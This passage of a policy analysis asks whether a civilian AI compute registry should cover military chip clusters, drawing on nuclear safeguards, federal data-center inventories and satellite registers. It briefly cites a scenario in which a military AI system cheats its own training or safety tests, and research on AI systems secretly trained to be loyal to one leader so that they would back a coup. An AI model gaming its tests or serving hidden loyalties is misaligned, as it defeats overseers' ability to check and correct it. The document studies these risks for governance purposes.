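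That presumption also matters for the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026. Such a ban can be relied on to stop a Pentagon project only if it expressly binds federal agencies.

### Four tests and one cluster

A legislator could exempt military clusters from a registry based on who owns the cluster, whose land it stands on, what the system does, or whether it is used only for defense. The data center disclosure bill now in the Senate combines ownership with exclusive use in its exception for federal centers. The federal AI inventories rely partly on what the system does, and the EU's energy directive relies on exclusive use. None of the three exempts clusters based on whose land they stand on, but now that the Army is leasing out parts of its bases, a legislator might see a base's boundary as the natural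 limit of military computing.

Suppose a developer leases land on an Army base, where it builds and owns a cluster of 50,000 H100s. The Army takes 30% of the capacity as rent and uses it for classified work. The developer sells the other 70% to ordinary businesses. Classified work normally has to run on separate machines, so assume 15,000 of the chips run only classified work.

| A cluster is exempt if ... | Chips on the registry | Chips exempt |
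|---|---|---|
| the government owns it | 50,000 | 0 |
| it stands on military land | 0 | 50,000 |
| it does national security work, to the extent that it does | 35,000 | 15,000 |
| it does nothing but defense work | 50,000 | 0 |

The developer owns everything, so it must declare everything. The Army could change that by taking ownership of the 15,000 chips it uses. They would cost about $465 million at the 2025 price, but the Army might not have to pay in cash, since the developer could hand over the racks as part of the rent. The chips would then be off the registry, though they would still do the same work in the same hall. However, the transfer would leave a paper trail, and few companies would sell chips that serve their commercial customers just to avoid declaring them.

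An exemption for military land would cover the whole cluster, including the 35,000 chips that serve businesses, while an identical cluster across the road would have to be declared. A developer that disliked the registry could therefore avoid it by building its next project on a base, and the Army is looking for tenants at nine bases. If the Fort Bliss complex reaches the three gigawatts estimated locally, it will have room for about three million H100-equivalents, or 20% to 30% of the rough national total given above, and the registry could miss all of them. The exact wording of the exemption could also produce odd results where the Air Force moves a base fence to leave a data center outside. The cluster would have to be declared if the exemption depended on being inside the fence, but not if it depended on who owned the land.

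There is little reason to treat leased military land as beyond civilian authority, since Congress already allows state and local governments to tax a private tenant's interest in it. A state-run registry would have a problem on some bases, where the state gave up its legislative power to the federal government long ago and its later laws generally don't apply. A federal registry would not have that problem.

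A test based on what the system does divides the cluster into exempt and non-exempt chips, which seems fair but takes some care to draft. Suppose a registry covers clusters of 40,000 H100-equivalents or more, and the cluster has 15,000 chips doing classified work and 35,000 doing commercial work. If the law subtracts the exempt chips before it applies the threshold, the remaining 35,000 fall below it and the developer has nothing to declare. A better law would apply the threshold to the whole cluster and then subtract the exempt chips.

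The number of exempt chips can also change without anyone moving a chip. If the Army raised its share from 30% to 60%, the number would double to 30,000, and only the Army and the developer would know. An agency decides what counts as classified, so it could enlarge the exemption by classifying more of its work. Under the American phrase "in whole or in part", the 15,000 classified chips might exempt all 50,000 if the hall counted as one system.

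Under an exclusive-use exemption, one commercial customer is enough to keep the whole cluster on the registry. The owner's best way to avoid this is to divide the hall. It could build a wall, give the classified part its own power supply and operator, and present that part as a separate data center that works only for the Army. The EU's reporting rules would recognize the division, since they require a separate report for each data center on a shared campus. The 15,000 chips in the classified part would then be exempt, and the rest would stay on the registry. The company might make most of these changes anyway for security reasons, so a registrar would have trouble proving that it made them to avoid the rules.

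Ownership and exclusive-use tests lead to the same result for this cluster, but to different results for a hall that does only classified work. The commercial cloud regions for secret data would be on the registry under an ownership test and off it under an exclusive-use test. Most of the growth in secret computing will probably happen in those regions, so an ownership test would give a registry the fullest coverage of military work, and the Pentagon would have the most reason to oppose it.

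### On the list but outside the rules

Legislators could also separate the duty to appear on a list from the duty to follow the rules. The EU's 2022 cybersecurity directive, NIS2, does roughly this (EUR-Lex, 2022). It excludes public bodies that work in defense or national security. A member country may also exempt specific private companies' defense work from the directive's security and incident-reporting requirements. It may take those companies off the official lists of covered companies only if they do defense or other security work exclusively.

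In the example, the developer would stay on the list because it has commercial customers. A compute registry that worked the same way would require it to declare all 50,000 chips. The registry office could then make rules for the 35,000 commercial chips, such as requiring notice of large training runs, while the government exempted the other 15,000.

The exemption for a company under NIS2 is close to a waiver, in which a named official decides to lift a rule that would otherwise apply. A government has to choose which companies to exempt, so it has a record of them. Exemptions from the EU's data center database require no such decision, so officials may not know whether a missing site is exempt, late or breaking the law.

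## What does a registry lose if it leaves military clusters out?

Exempting military clusters from a registry would make it harder to account for chips outside those clusters, even though the US government probably owns only 1% to 5% of the country's AI chips. Any chip missing from the registry could belong to an exempt cluster, so the registry office could not tell a secret government data center from a smuggler's warehouse. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026), a survey of AI rules, faced the same problem with legal documents. It left out defense rules partly because governments often do not publish them, so a researcher who finds none cannot tell whether any exist.

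An exemption also creates an obvious place to hide a training run. Baker and colleagues reason that a cheater will pick the part of a verification system with the lowest chance of detection, so the system is about as reliable as its weakest part. Inspectors could count every chip in every commercial data center and still miss a run on a military base.

### A material balance for chips

Nuclear accountants look for missing material with a material balance, a check that what came in, less what went out, equals what is on hand. The same sum works for the chips in one country:

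acquired − exported − scrapped − registered = unexplained

Suppose a country has acquired 10 million H100-equivalents, exported 0.3 million, scrapped 0.1 million and registered 9.2 million, which leaves 0.4 million unexplained. The figures are invented, but 10 million is at the low end of the rough estimate for the United States.

Take an H100's exact peak speed, 989 teraFLOP/s (9.89 × 10^14 operations per second), and assume that a training run achieves 40% of it. In 30 days, or 2,592,000 seconds, the unexplained chips could perform:

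400,000 × 9.89 × 10^14 × 0.4 × 2,592,000 ≈ 4 × 10^26 operations

This is four times the 2023 American reporting threshold for models.

The 400,000 figure is an upper limit, since the chips are unlikely to be in one place. Some will be in transit or in storerooms, and some will be in clusters too small to register. That last group could be very large if the registry had a high threshold. Under the 2023 American threshold of about 100,000 H100s, the unexplained chips might include millions in ordinary company data centers, and a secret military stock of a few hundred thousand would not stand out. A chip balance therefore needs a low threshold or a good estimate of how many chips small clusters hold.

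The number acquired is probably the easiest to find. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* notes that fewer than 20 facilities fabricate the most advanced AI chips and a few companies design nearly all of them, so sales records would cover most of the total. Smuggling makes exports harder to count. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, the draft treaty with the threshold of 16 H100-equivalents, estimates that smugglers have taken between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China. Not all of those chips came through the United States, but the range is more than twice as wide as the gap in the example.

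Even careful accounting leaves some material unaccounted for. When the US Energy Department published a history of its plutonium stock in 1996, it could not account for 2.8 of the 111 tonnes it had acquired since the 1940s. It blamed measurement errors, poor records and material stuck in equipment, among other causes. Chips are separate objects with serial numbers, so a chip balance should be more accurate. But an error of the same proportion, 2.5%, would be 250,000 chips in the example, or more than half the gap.

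In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) point out that if some chips always go missing, a state can move others to a secret data center and plausibly deny it. The draft treaty tries to limit such losses by counting every broken chip as working until officials certify its destruction.

### What one military total would change

Now suppose that the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies jointly declare that they hold 0.35 million H100-equivalents outside the registry. They name no sites and describe no work. The unexplained number falls from 0.4 million to 0.05 million, with a large effect on what the missing chips could do:

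| | No military total | Military total of 0.35 million |
|---|---|---|
| Unexplained H100-equivalents | 400,000 | 50,000 |
| Operations in 30 days | 4 × 10^26 | 5 × 10^25 |
| Time for a run of 10^26 operations | 7 days | 59 days |
| Time for a run of 10^24 operations | Under 2 hours | 14 hours |

One number would therefore remove seven-eighths of the gap. Whether the remainder is small enough depends on the rule the registry supports. The draft treaty would ban training runs above 10^24 operations, which about 80 H100s could reach in a year. No national balance will be accurate to 80 chips in 10 million, so a government enforcing that ban would have to rely on informers and intelligence to find small hidden clusters. A limit of 10^26 operations would tolerate larger counting errors, since a cheat would need about 8,000 chips for a year to reach it. Even then, 50,000 unexplained chips would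 be enough for six such runs a year.

The agencies' total must also leave out any chip that a contractor has already registered. Companies own much of the hardware that agencies use, and a company such as Amazon might register its classified cloud regions while the agencies included the same chips in their own total. If that happened to 200,000 of the 350,000 chips, the office would subtract them twice, and the real gap would be 250,000 chips, five times what the office thought. To avoid this, the agencies would need to know what their contractors have filed.

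An unchecked total is only as reliable as the agencies that declare it. If they declared 0.4 million chips, the gap would close completely and the office would stop looking for the last 50,000, whoever had them. If they declared only 0.1 million, the office might spend a year looking for smuggled chips that were actually on a military base. The agencies could also make honest mistakes. The Pentagon failed its first seven full financial audits, from 2018 to 2024, partly because it lacked reliable records of its own property, including property that contractors hold. A total can be tested without revealing the sites behind it, but someone outside the agencies would have to do the testing.

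### A draft treaty without a military exemption

Aaron Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a California nonprofit, wrote the draft treaty for a coalition led by the United States and China. It has no military exemption, so armed forces and intelligence agencies would have to declare every cluster above the threshold. The first register would be due in 120 days, with updates at least every 90 days. Entries would include locations, chips, networking and, where available, serial numbers. A country would also have to give 14 days' notice before moving AI chips and get approval from the treaty's technical body.

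The technical body could allow larger training runs for activities it considered safe. The draft gives self-driving vehicles and medical technology as examples, but not defense. Its one concession to national security is in how inspectors check what the chips are doing. At sensitive sites, they might rely more on automated monitoring, and foreign inspectors might have less physical access. The commentary acknowledges that armed forces and intelligence agencies may not want any monitoring, but it still requires confirmation that they are not doing dangerous AI work. It also warns that lighter checks could weaken the treaty if other countries saw them as unfair.

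Of the four powers, the draft would apply the power to list to military clusters in full and soften only the power to inspect. That is a sensible compromise, because the balance can work without a foreign inspector in every hall as long as every chip is on the register.

However, the draft is weak on inspections of military bases. A country that suspected a hidden cluster in another could request a challenge inspection, a visit at 24 hours' notice, but every member of the treaty's executive council would have to agree. The council would at first consist of the United States and China, so either could block a visit to one of its own bases, although a refusal would do little to reassure the other.

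Inspectors would have to rely on indirect evidence. According to the draft, even classified programs probably bought their chips through traceable channels at some point, so inspectors could compare a declared military total with samples of sales records. An agency could undermine this check by buying through front companies, but that becomes harder as the number of chips grows. A purchase of 350,000 H100s would cost about $11 billion at the 2025 price, and a chipmaker would want to know who the buyer was.

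*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* advises governments not to put AI data centers in sensitive military facilities, because verification there could be much harder. The US Army is now offering developers land at nine bases. If commercial clusters are built there, inspectors may need military permission to count chips unrelated to the armed forces.

### Is a civilian-only registry still worth having?

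A government could reasonably start with civilian clusters and leave the military ones for later. Aarne and Petrie's proposal for checking selected data centers depends on a tamper-resistant processor, attached to each AI chip, that could prove facts about the chip's work without revealing the work itself. A company could use these proofs to show that no forbidden training run had taken place in its data center. Outsiders could also match each model on the market to a declared training run. A model from a secret run would have no match, so its developer could not sell it without revealing the run.

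That last check works well against companies, which need customers to pay for their training runs, but it would not work against an intelligence agency that trained a model for its own use.

Aarne and Petrie also expect that, in many cases, states will trust their own intelligence services to find a rival's military sites. Civilian checks would then add assurance that companies were not secretly doing military work. But they accept that checks on some data centers reveal nothing about the others, and that governments could keep racing in secret. For other countries, they write, checks on government and military projects could matter even more than checks on companies. They do not think anyone could conclusively prove that a country has no secret government data centers, partly because a government can press companies to falsify records. They do think unaccounted-for chips could shrink to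 about the level of other marginal sources, such as gaming hardware.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that international proposals depend on on-chip meters, cryptographic proofs and other tools that do not yet meet the standard governments would need. Until they do, a registry office will mostly have to count chips, visit buildings and read electricity meters, none of which it could do at an exempt cluster.

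*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) instead proposes limiting computing power for military AI alone, arguing that this would not hold back commercial innovation. It also hypothesizes that computing power may be a better guide to risk in military systems than in general ones, though this still needs research. The hypothesis is open to doubt because small models may often be enough for narrow military purposes, as Baker and colleagues note. A drone that recognizes tanks, for example, does not need a model from a 100,000-chip cluster. A military limit would make more sense for large general models that plan operations or find software flaws, and enforcing it would require a count of military chips.

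A civilian-only registry would also need a clear line between civilian and military computing. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025) warns that the armed forces' use of commercial clouds and models is blurring that line. Under the 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions, a civilian building can become a lawful target if it makes an effective contribution to military action, but it is unclear how this applies to a data center with both civilian and military customers. A hospital that rents computing there might want to know that it shares the building with an army, but it could not learn this from a registry that left out military use.

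How much a country loses by leaving military clusters out therefore depends on what it wants the registry for. A civilian registry would mostly be enough for regulating AI companies at home. It would be less useful for convincing China that the United States is keeping to a treaty, because China would worry most about the missing clusters.

### What nuclear safeguards left out

The nuclear inspection system has worked with military exclusions for more than 50 years. These exclusions are widest for the five recognized nuclear-weapon states, which choose the facilities they offer for inspection. The American agreement with the IAEA, in force since 1980, excludes activities of direct national security significance and lets the United States remove a facility from its list. The IAEA has inspected only a few of the listed facilities at a time, since it has little reason to spend money looking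 for secret bomb-making in a country that already has thousands of warheads.

Countries without nuclear weapons have a much narrower exclusion. The Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids them to make nuclear explosives but allows other military uses of nuclear material, mainly in submarine reactors. Paragraph 14 of the IAEA's model agreement (INFCIRC/153, 1972) sets out how a country can withdraw material from safeguards for such a use. The country must tell the agency about the activity and promise not to use the material for weapons. The country and the agency then agree on when safeguards will stop and resume. While the material is outside safeguards, the country must keep the agency informed of its "total quantity and composition". The agency does not approve the military activity or receive classified information about it.

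A compute registry could adopt nearly the same procedure. An agency that took 50,000 chips out of the registry would report their number and model, and it would register them again if it sold them or moved them to civilian work. The office would learn nothing about the building or the programs running there, but it would know the total number of chips in military use, so the material balance would still work.

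The European Atomic Energy Community (Euratom) has its own inspectors, who work even in France, a nuclear-weapon state. Article 84 of its 1957 treaty bars them from inspecting defense material only while a plant is specially processing it for defense, or after it has moved from there to a military site. Until then, they may check it like any other material. A similar rule for chips would let a registrar track them from the factory through customs and the distributor until they enter a military data hall. The registrar could then work out the military total from deliveries, even if no agency declared it.

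No country had used paragraph 14 when Australia, Britain and the United States announced the AUKUS partnership in September 2021. Under the partnership, Australia is to receive submarines with reactors that run on weapons-grade uranium. Outside estimates put the amount in each reactor at hundreds of kilograms, while the IAEA treats 25 kilograms of the key isotope, uranium-235, as roughly enough for a bomb. Australia has promised not to enrich uranium or reprocess fuel, and says the reactors will arrive as welded units that never need refueling. In 2023 it asked the IAEA to begin negotiating the arrangement that paragraph 14 requires.

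China objects that the transfer would violate the Non-Proliferation Treaty and that all IAEA members should decide how paragraph 14 applies. The three partners reply that the treaty permits naval reactors and that Australia and the agency should negotiate the terms. In 2021, James Acton, a nuclear policy expert at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, considered Australia unlikely to build a bomb but feared that other countries would cite the precedent and use a submarine program as cover for building one. Iran had told the IAEA in 2018 that it planned to build naval reactors.

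The same could happen with chips. The first agency to withdraw a cluster might have an excellent reason, but every later applicant could then seek the same terms, including governments that the agency's own country distrusts. Companies would also want the exemption, much as some reactor developers have sought approval from the Energy Department instead of the civilian Nuclear Regulatory Commission. It would be wise to settle who decides what counts as military use before anyone applies.

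Chips would need more frequent reports than submarine fuel. A sealed reactor can run for about 30 years, so an inspector could in principle count it on arrival and again when it leaves service. Data centers replace their chips every few years and move them between halls, so a military total would soon be out of date without regular updates like those in the draft treaty.

### Secret projects and concentrated power

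Critics of secret government AI projects fear, among other things, that an accident will stay hidden. Aarne and Petrie imagine a military data center where an AI system tries to cheat its own training or safety tests. The government might want to warn other countries, but they could suspect a trick to slow them down. If the data center kept records that outsiders could verify, the warning would be easier to believe. Secrecy could also make governments race harder, because each would have to guess how far the others had got.

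The most serious domestic fear is that a few people could use such a project to take or keep power. The draft treaty's commentary predicts that, on the current path, perhaps one to ten people would control the first superintelligence. That prediction concerns a private company, possibly working with the government, but a classified program could have just as few people in charge. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, explains how a small group could use AI to do this. Rulers have always needed soldiers and officials to carry out their orders, and enough refusals can stop a coup. AI systems that did those jobs might never refuse, especially if someone had secretly trained them to be loyal to one leader. Aarne and Petrie similarly argue in a footnote that if a country's military is largely AI-based, whoever controls the AI systems has de facto control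 of the country.

A registry would be a limited defense against a coup, because it could not show whom an AI system obeys and a coup might need far fewer chips than a large training run. But it could reveal that a military program was growing. If the declared military total rose from 350,000 to 2 million in a year, legislators would have a reason to ask why.

Defenders of the current system can reply that elected officials already control such projects. The president commands the armed forces, and Congress votes on their budget each year. By law, the president must keep the two intelligence committees "fully and currently informed" of intelligence activities. These committees can demand documents and cut off funding, which a registry office could not do. On this view, a civilian registrar would give more people access to secrets while adding little control.

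The reply is a strong one, but committees can act only on what they know. In 1943 Senator Harry Truman's committee on war spending asked about a huge construction project at Hanford, Washington. The secretary of war asked him to stop, and he did. The plant was being built to make plutonium for the atomic bomb, and Truman was fully briefed on the bomb only after he became president in 1945. In March 2013 the director of national intelligence, James Clapper, denied at a public Senate hearing that the NSA knowingly collected data on millions of Americans. Senator Ron Wyden, who had asked the question, knew the answer was wrong but could not say so because the program was secret.

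Secrecy may well have been right in the first case, during a world war, but both cases show that a legislator can have the power to investigate and still be unable to use it. A regularly reported figure for military chips would help because a committee would receive it without having to know what to ask.

Baker and colleagues warn that verification can itself centralize information and power. A civilian-only registry would be especially one-sided, because the government would know where every large company kept its chips, but the public would know nothing about the government's chips.

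Including military clusters would not correct this if the information stayed inside the executive branch. The head of the registry office would normally answer to the same president as the secretary of defense, and a president who was misusing a secret AI program could order both to keep quiet. The military total would also have to reach Congress to serve as a check on that president.

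## Have civilian offices kept lists that include military assets?

Civilian offices already keep lists that include military assets, so a compute registry with military entries would have precedents. The closest are lists of federal data centers, government radio frequencies, nuclear material and objects launched into space. The lists differ in what the armed forces must report, what they may withhold and who checks the entries. None of the offices that keep them can direct a military operation, so the lists are mainly evidence about a civilian office's power to record military assets, not to control how they are used.

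### The federal data-center inventory

From December 2014 to October 2022, federal law required the Pentagon to list its data centers for a civilian office. Congress imposed the requirement to save money. The number of federal data centers had grown from 432 in 1998 to 2,094 in 2010, and some of the government's servers were barely used, according to *Data Center Optimization* (2020), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress.

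Section 834 of the 2015 defense authorization act, which Wifcon's *Federal Data Center Consolidation Initiative* reproduces, covered 24 agencies, including the Defense and Energy Departments, and all their components. Each agency had to send the White House budget office a yearly inventory of the data centers it owned, operated or maintained, or that someone else ran on its behalf. The Defense Department could instead send its own defense-wide plan if it contained a comparable inventory.

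This wording also covered contractors' buildings. For example, a data hall that a cloud company ran for the NSA would have belonged on the inventory, because the NSA is part of the Defense Department. A hall run for the CIA would not have, since the CIA is independent and was not one of the 24 agencies.

The Secretary of Defense and the Director of National Intelligence could each waive any part of section 834 for a national security system if they decided it served national security. The budget office had no role in the decision, but within 30 days the official had to send four congressional committees, including both intelligence committees, a statement describing and explaining the waiver. It is unclear whether either official ever used this power, since the law did not require anyone to publish the statements.

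Unlike an exemption from the EU's data-center database, a waiver therefore left a record. But the statement did not have to give the number or size of the data centers left off the list, so a committee could have learned that the Pentagon had waived the duty for some intelligence systems without knowing whether that meant two rooms or forty buildings. A chip registry with a similar waiver would need to require a total in each notice.

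### How many data centers did the Pentagon have?

The answer changed with the definition:

| Date | Defense data centers | What counted |
|---|---|---|
| Fiscal year 2010 | 772 | Rooms over 500 square feet that met an industry classification |
| September 2015 | 3,115, of which 568 had closed | Any closet, room, floor or building with computer systems for handling data |
| October 2018 | 714 open | Purpose-built, physically separate spaces |

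The first two counts come from a 2016 audit by the DoD Inspector General, *DoD's Efforts to Consolidate Data Centers Need Improvement*. In March 2012, the budget office widened the definition of a data center because small server rooms also used a lot of resources. The Pentagon's count passed 1,000 that year and kept rising as the armed forces found more rooms that met the new definition. In the last three months of 2015, the list grew from 3,115 to 3,345.

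In June 2019 the budget office narrowed the definition of a data center again. GAO took the October 2018 figure from an inventory the Pentagon filed in August 2019, so that figure also follows the new rules. The Pentagon expected to close 172 of its 714 centers within the fiscal year, leaving 542.

Some of the fall since 2015 reflects real closures, but the narrower definition of a data center probably explains more of it. *How Many Data Centers Does the Department of Defense Actually Have?*, a blog post from the software company Deltek, gives an earlier count of 3,065 defense data centers. Of these, 1,934 (63%) were "non-tiered", meaning they lacked at least one feature such as dedicated cooling or a backup generator. After 2019, the department no longer had to report most non-tiered centers.

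The change removed about 2,000 facilities from the list government-wide, but GAO does not give the Pentagon's share. At least 260 of the removed facilities were larger than 1,000 square feet and stayed open. According to HSToday's summary, a later GAO review put the number excluded since May 2019 at about 4,500.

Floor space would be a poor threshold for a compute registry. A modern AI rack can hold 72 chips, so a 1,000-square-foot room with 20 racks could hold 1,440 if it had enough power and cooling. An ordinary server room of the same size might hold no AI chips. The inventory counted either room as one data center, and it would have counted El Capitan as one too.

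Agencies could also ask the budget office to drop particular facilities. If the office did not refuse in writing within 30 days, the facility came off the list. When GAO reviewed this process in 2020, it found no record of the office's decisions, so an outsider could not tell whether anyone had examined a request. GAO later confirmed that the office had fixed this by adding columns to the inventory for its decisions. The office never followed GAO's other advice, to keep listing the dropped facilities even if they no longer had to meet any targets.

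### How accurate were the entries?

The military's data center records were unreliable, at least in 2015. The DoD Inspector General checked 119 data centers belonging to the Army, Navy, Marine Corps and Defense Information Systems Agency, and found inaccurate information for 68 (57%). The sample was not random, so the percentage may not hold for their other data centers. The auditors left out the Air Force because an Air Force official acknowledged that the service had "severely underreported" its data centers.

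In April 2015, less than a year before the audit came out, the Pentagon's chief information officer had declared the same database valid and begun using it for reports to Congress. The auditors blamed unclear instructions and the lack of an effective process for checking entries. They also disagreed with the Defense Information Systems Agency about what to enter, because the agency argued that two of its facilities were not data centers.

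The auditors were looking at a list of buildings the department was supposed to be closing, and many of the errors were probably ordinary bookkeeping mistakes rather than a result of secrecy. A registry office should therefore expect the first military chip count to be wrong even if the Pentagon cooperates fully.

The budget office was supposed to decide whether each inventory was complete, and GAO had to verify the quality of the inventories every year. For its 2020 report, GAO did this by comparing the inventories with other documents and a public dashboard, without visiting any data centers. Such a comparison can reveal conflicting figures but not a data center missing from all of those sources.

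Electricity meters would have provided a useful independent check, but the Pentagon had told the budget office in 2011 that most of its data centers did not have them. Large AI clusters use so much power that somebody almost certainly measures it, but a registrar would have difficulty getting the readings.

The reporting requirement excluded tactical and mobile data centers, which the armed forces can deploy with troops, from the start. That gap would matter little for a registry of large clusters, because armies do not move clusters of 50,000 chips with their troops.

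### What happened to commercial cloud?

The 2019 rules removed commercial cloud services from the inventory. *Update to Data Center Optimization Initiative (DCOI)* (Kent, 2019), the budget office's memo to the agencies, stated that these services "are not data centers" for its purposes. Agencies already reported their cloud spending through the budget process, and the office did not want to ask twice. But spending figures do not show where a cluster is or how many chips it has.

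This exclusion made the inventory a poor measure of computing power, because agencies were moving their work to the cloud. The Pentagon closed 46 data centers in fiscal year 2020, against a goal of 17, according to an update to GAO's *Data Center Optimization* (2019). If a closed center's work moved to Amazon or Microsoft, the inventory recorded one fewer data center, even though the Pentagon might have been using more computing than before.

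The same memo treated supercomputers more sensibly. Agencies could ask to exempt high-performance computing sites and other special facilities from closure targets, but the sites stayed on the inventory, so the budget office had a record of sites it did not expect to close.

The inventory law expired in October 2022. Congress replaced it in December 2023 with the Federal Data Center Enhancement Act, which concerned the security and reliability of data centers. In *Implementation Guidance for the Federal Data Center Enhancement Act*, Martorana (2025) told agencies to report whether they complied with the new standards but did not ask for a general inventory. An agency planning a major new data center also had to notify the budget office and two congressional committees. A compute registry would benefit from a similar rule, because it is easier to ask about a cluster before secret work begins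 there.

The 2025 guidance covered data centers that contractors ran for an agency, even where the agency was one tenant among many. It generally excluded private data centers whose only link to the agency was a commercial cloud service also sold to a wide variety of customers. A cloud region built only for secret work does not obviously fit that exclusion, so the guidance may have covered some of these regions. The agencies decided such cases themselves. They also reported on their own compliance, according to the official page *Federal Data Center Enhancement Act*.

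These rules have also lapsed. In November 2026, GAO's *Federal Data Centers* reported that the law behind them had expired on October 1 and recommended that Congress renew or replace it. By August, none of the 21 agencies with data centers had fully met all five of the budget office's requirements.

Congress extended some other expiring technology laws. A stopgap measure keeps a law on sharing information about cyberattacks in force until December 11, according to *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization* (DiMolfetta, 2026). The August draft of the stopgap, *Authorizing Extensions* (Senate Appropriations Committee, 2026), included that law and a fund for modernizing government technology, but not the data-center law. Therefore, no US law now in force appears to require the Pentagon to give a civilian office a full list of its data centers.

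### The radio-frequency master file

The Commerce Department has had more lasting success with military radios. Since 1934, American law has put the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) in charge of licensing companies, local governments and the public to use the airwaves, and the president in charge of assigning frequencies to federal stations. The president has delegated that task to the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an office of the Commerce Department.

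An agency that wants to use a transmitter in the United States applies to NTIA for a frequency. The application gives details such as the transmitter's location, power and type of signal, so that engineers can work out whether it would interfere with others. If NTIA approves the application, the assignment goes into a database called the Government Master File. The file is not public. It covers the United States and its territories, so it does not cover the radios that American troops use abroad.

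The armed forces take part in decisions about who may use which frequency through the Interdepartment Radio Advisory Committee (IRAC). NTIA's *IRAC Functions and Responsibilities* lists 19 member departments and agencies, including the Army, Navy and Air Force. The CIA is not a member, but NTIA, a civilian office, represents it on one or more subcommittees.

The Military Assignment Group, a panel of military officers chaired by the Air Force, determines whether NTIA should approve applications for frequencies between 225 and 399.9 megahertz, a range that military aircraft use heavily. The exception is 328.6 to 335.4 megahertz, where transmitters guide airliners down to the runway. A group under the Federal Aviation Administration handles applications for those frequencies.

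A registry office could copy this arrangement. A group of cleared military officers could review the entries for defense clusters, while the civilian office kept the register and made the formal decisions. The obvious weakness is that the officers would be reviewing their own services' entries. In radio, the members at least compete with one another, since the Navy may take a frequency that the Air Force wanted. Military clusters on different bases do not interfere with each other, so an officer would have less reason to question another service's entry.

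The system can include secret transmitters. NTIA's record format has a field for security classification, so an agency can file a secret assignment in much the same form as an ordinary one. Staff must handle it under the rules for classified information. Neither the number of classified assignments nor the quality of their records appears to be public, so it is hard to judge how complete the secret part is.

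GAO did examine the quality of the data as a whole, and found in 2011 that NTIA's data system was antiquated and lacked adequate controls to ensure that agencies' entries were accurate. NTIA was building a replacement but expected it to take years. It also relied heavily on the agencies to judge how much spectrum they needed. NTIA had by then been in charge of federal frequencies for more than three decades, so a registry office should not assume that practice alone will make its records reliable.

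The number of assignments is also a poor measure of how much equipment there is. One assignment may cover a single radar or a large number of handheld radios across a wide area. That is enough detail to prevent interference, but a compute registry that allowed similar entries, such as one line for "Army clusters in Texas", would also need to list the number of chips.

The FCC keeps separate records for its own licensees and sends a representative to the advisory committee. Governments could divide a compute registry in the same way, with one office for commercial clusters and another for federal ones. The two offices would have to compare records often, because companies own many of the chips that federal agencies use.

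### The nuclear-material database

The United States also tracks civilian and military nuclear material in one national database, the Nuclear Materials Management and Safeguards System. The NNSA, which maintains the country's warheads, runs it jointly with the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses commercial nuclear plants. Both agencies are outside the Defense Department, although the NNSA has a stake in the weapons material it tracks.

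The database works by double entry. When one plant ships material to another, the sender reports what it sent and the receiver reports what arrived. If the two reports disagree, someone has to explain the difference. Commercial plants must report shipments of as little as one gram of plutonium or of the uranium isotopes that can fuel a bomb. Plants also regularly report what they have on hand.

The defense material in the database includes stocks at the Energy Department's weapons sites, which report to the database under the department's own rules. It also includes highly enriched uranium at the two private plants that make fuel for the Navy's reactors, one in Virginia and one in Tennessee. Both plants have NRC licenses and report as other licensees do. Public documents are less clear about how the database treats uranium inside a working submarine or plutonium inside a warhead held by the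 armed forces.

The Energy Department's 1996 plutonium history, which drew on this database, shows how much a government can publish about such a stock. The department reported a national total of 99.5 tonnes and broke down most of the material outside weapons by site. It gave a single figure of 66.1 tonnes for the warheads and the Pantex plant in Texas, where workers assemble and dismantle them, so it did not reveal how much plutonium was in the warheads alone.

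A compute registry could publish a single military total in the same way and let only a few of its officials see the individual entries, even if other users shared the database.

Even rules that require nuclear material to be tracked by the gram have not produced a perfect list. In 2009 the Energy Department's inspector general reviewed 40 facilities where government nuclear material was on loan to universities, companies and other licensees, and found that the department could not accurately account for the quantities and locations of the material at 15 of them. These were mostly not weapons sites, so the finding does not measure how well the weapons complex tracks its material. It does show that records can go wrong when one organization owns an item and another holds it, as is usual with rented AI chips.

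Double entry, in which both parties report each transfer, would help a chip registry more than any other feature of these lists. If Nvidia or a server maker reported each large sale and the buyer reported each delivery, an agency could not leave 20,000 chips off the register without creating a mismatch. The NNSA and the NRC can compare the two reports because both parties must file. If a military buyer were exempt from filing, the registrar would have only the seller's report.

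### Military satellites

States that have joined the 1975 Registration Convention must tell the United Nations about every object they launch into orbit or beyond, with no exception for military satellites. The UN's Office for Outer Space Affairs keeps the international register. The State Department, a civilian agency, keeps the US national register, including the entries for spy satellites.

An entry must include only five things:

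- the launching state or states
- a name or registration number
- the date and place of launch
- the basic shape of the orbit
- the satellite's "general function"

The last of these, the stated function, can be very general. Russia's usual entry for a military satellite gives its function as carrying out assignments for the Ministry of Defense. The United States has registered spy satellites under a category for practical uses of space technology "such as weather or communications". A reader could not tell from the American description that the satellites were military, though neither country's description is exactly false.

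A register entry with a date, an orbit and the name of a ministry says little about how a satellite will be used. For example, Russia launched Cosmos 2542 from Plesetsk in November 2019, and it soon released a smaller satellite. In early 2020 the head of the US Space Force announced that the pair had been following an American government satellite, widely believed to be a spy satellite, which nobody could have predicted from such an entry.

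The orbits in the register may also be out of date, because the convention lets states add information later but does not require them to report each maneuver. States need only register an object "as soon as practicable", which some have taken to mean months or longer. The UN has no inspectors to check what states send. Still, by the UN's count, nearly 90% of the satellites and other spacecraft launched so far are on the register.

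Military satellites are probably registered mainly because they are very hard to hide. A rocket launch is visible from far away, and amateurs with modest equipment track spy satellites whose orbits the US military omits from its public catalog. Registering a satellite therefore mostly confirms what a government's rivals can already see. A data center is also visible, but the chips inside it are not, so disclosing a chip count would give away more about an intelligence agency than disclosing a launch date.

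Even so, entries with very little detail can help people count military assets. Anyone who wants to know roughly how many satellites Russia has launched for its defense ministry can start with the register and then look for gaps. An entry for an AI cluster could be just as brief, such as "40,000 chips, national defense".

### What do the armed forces get by filing?

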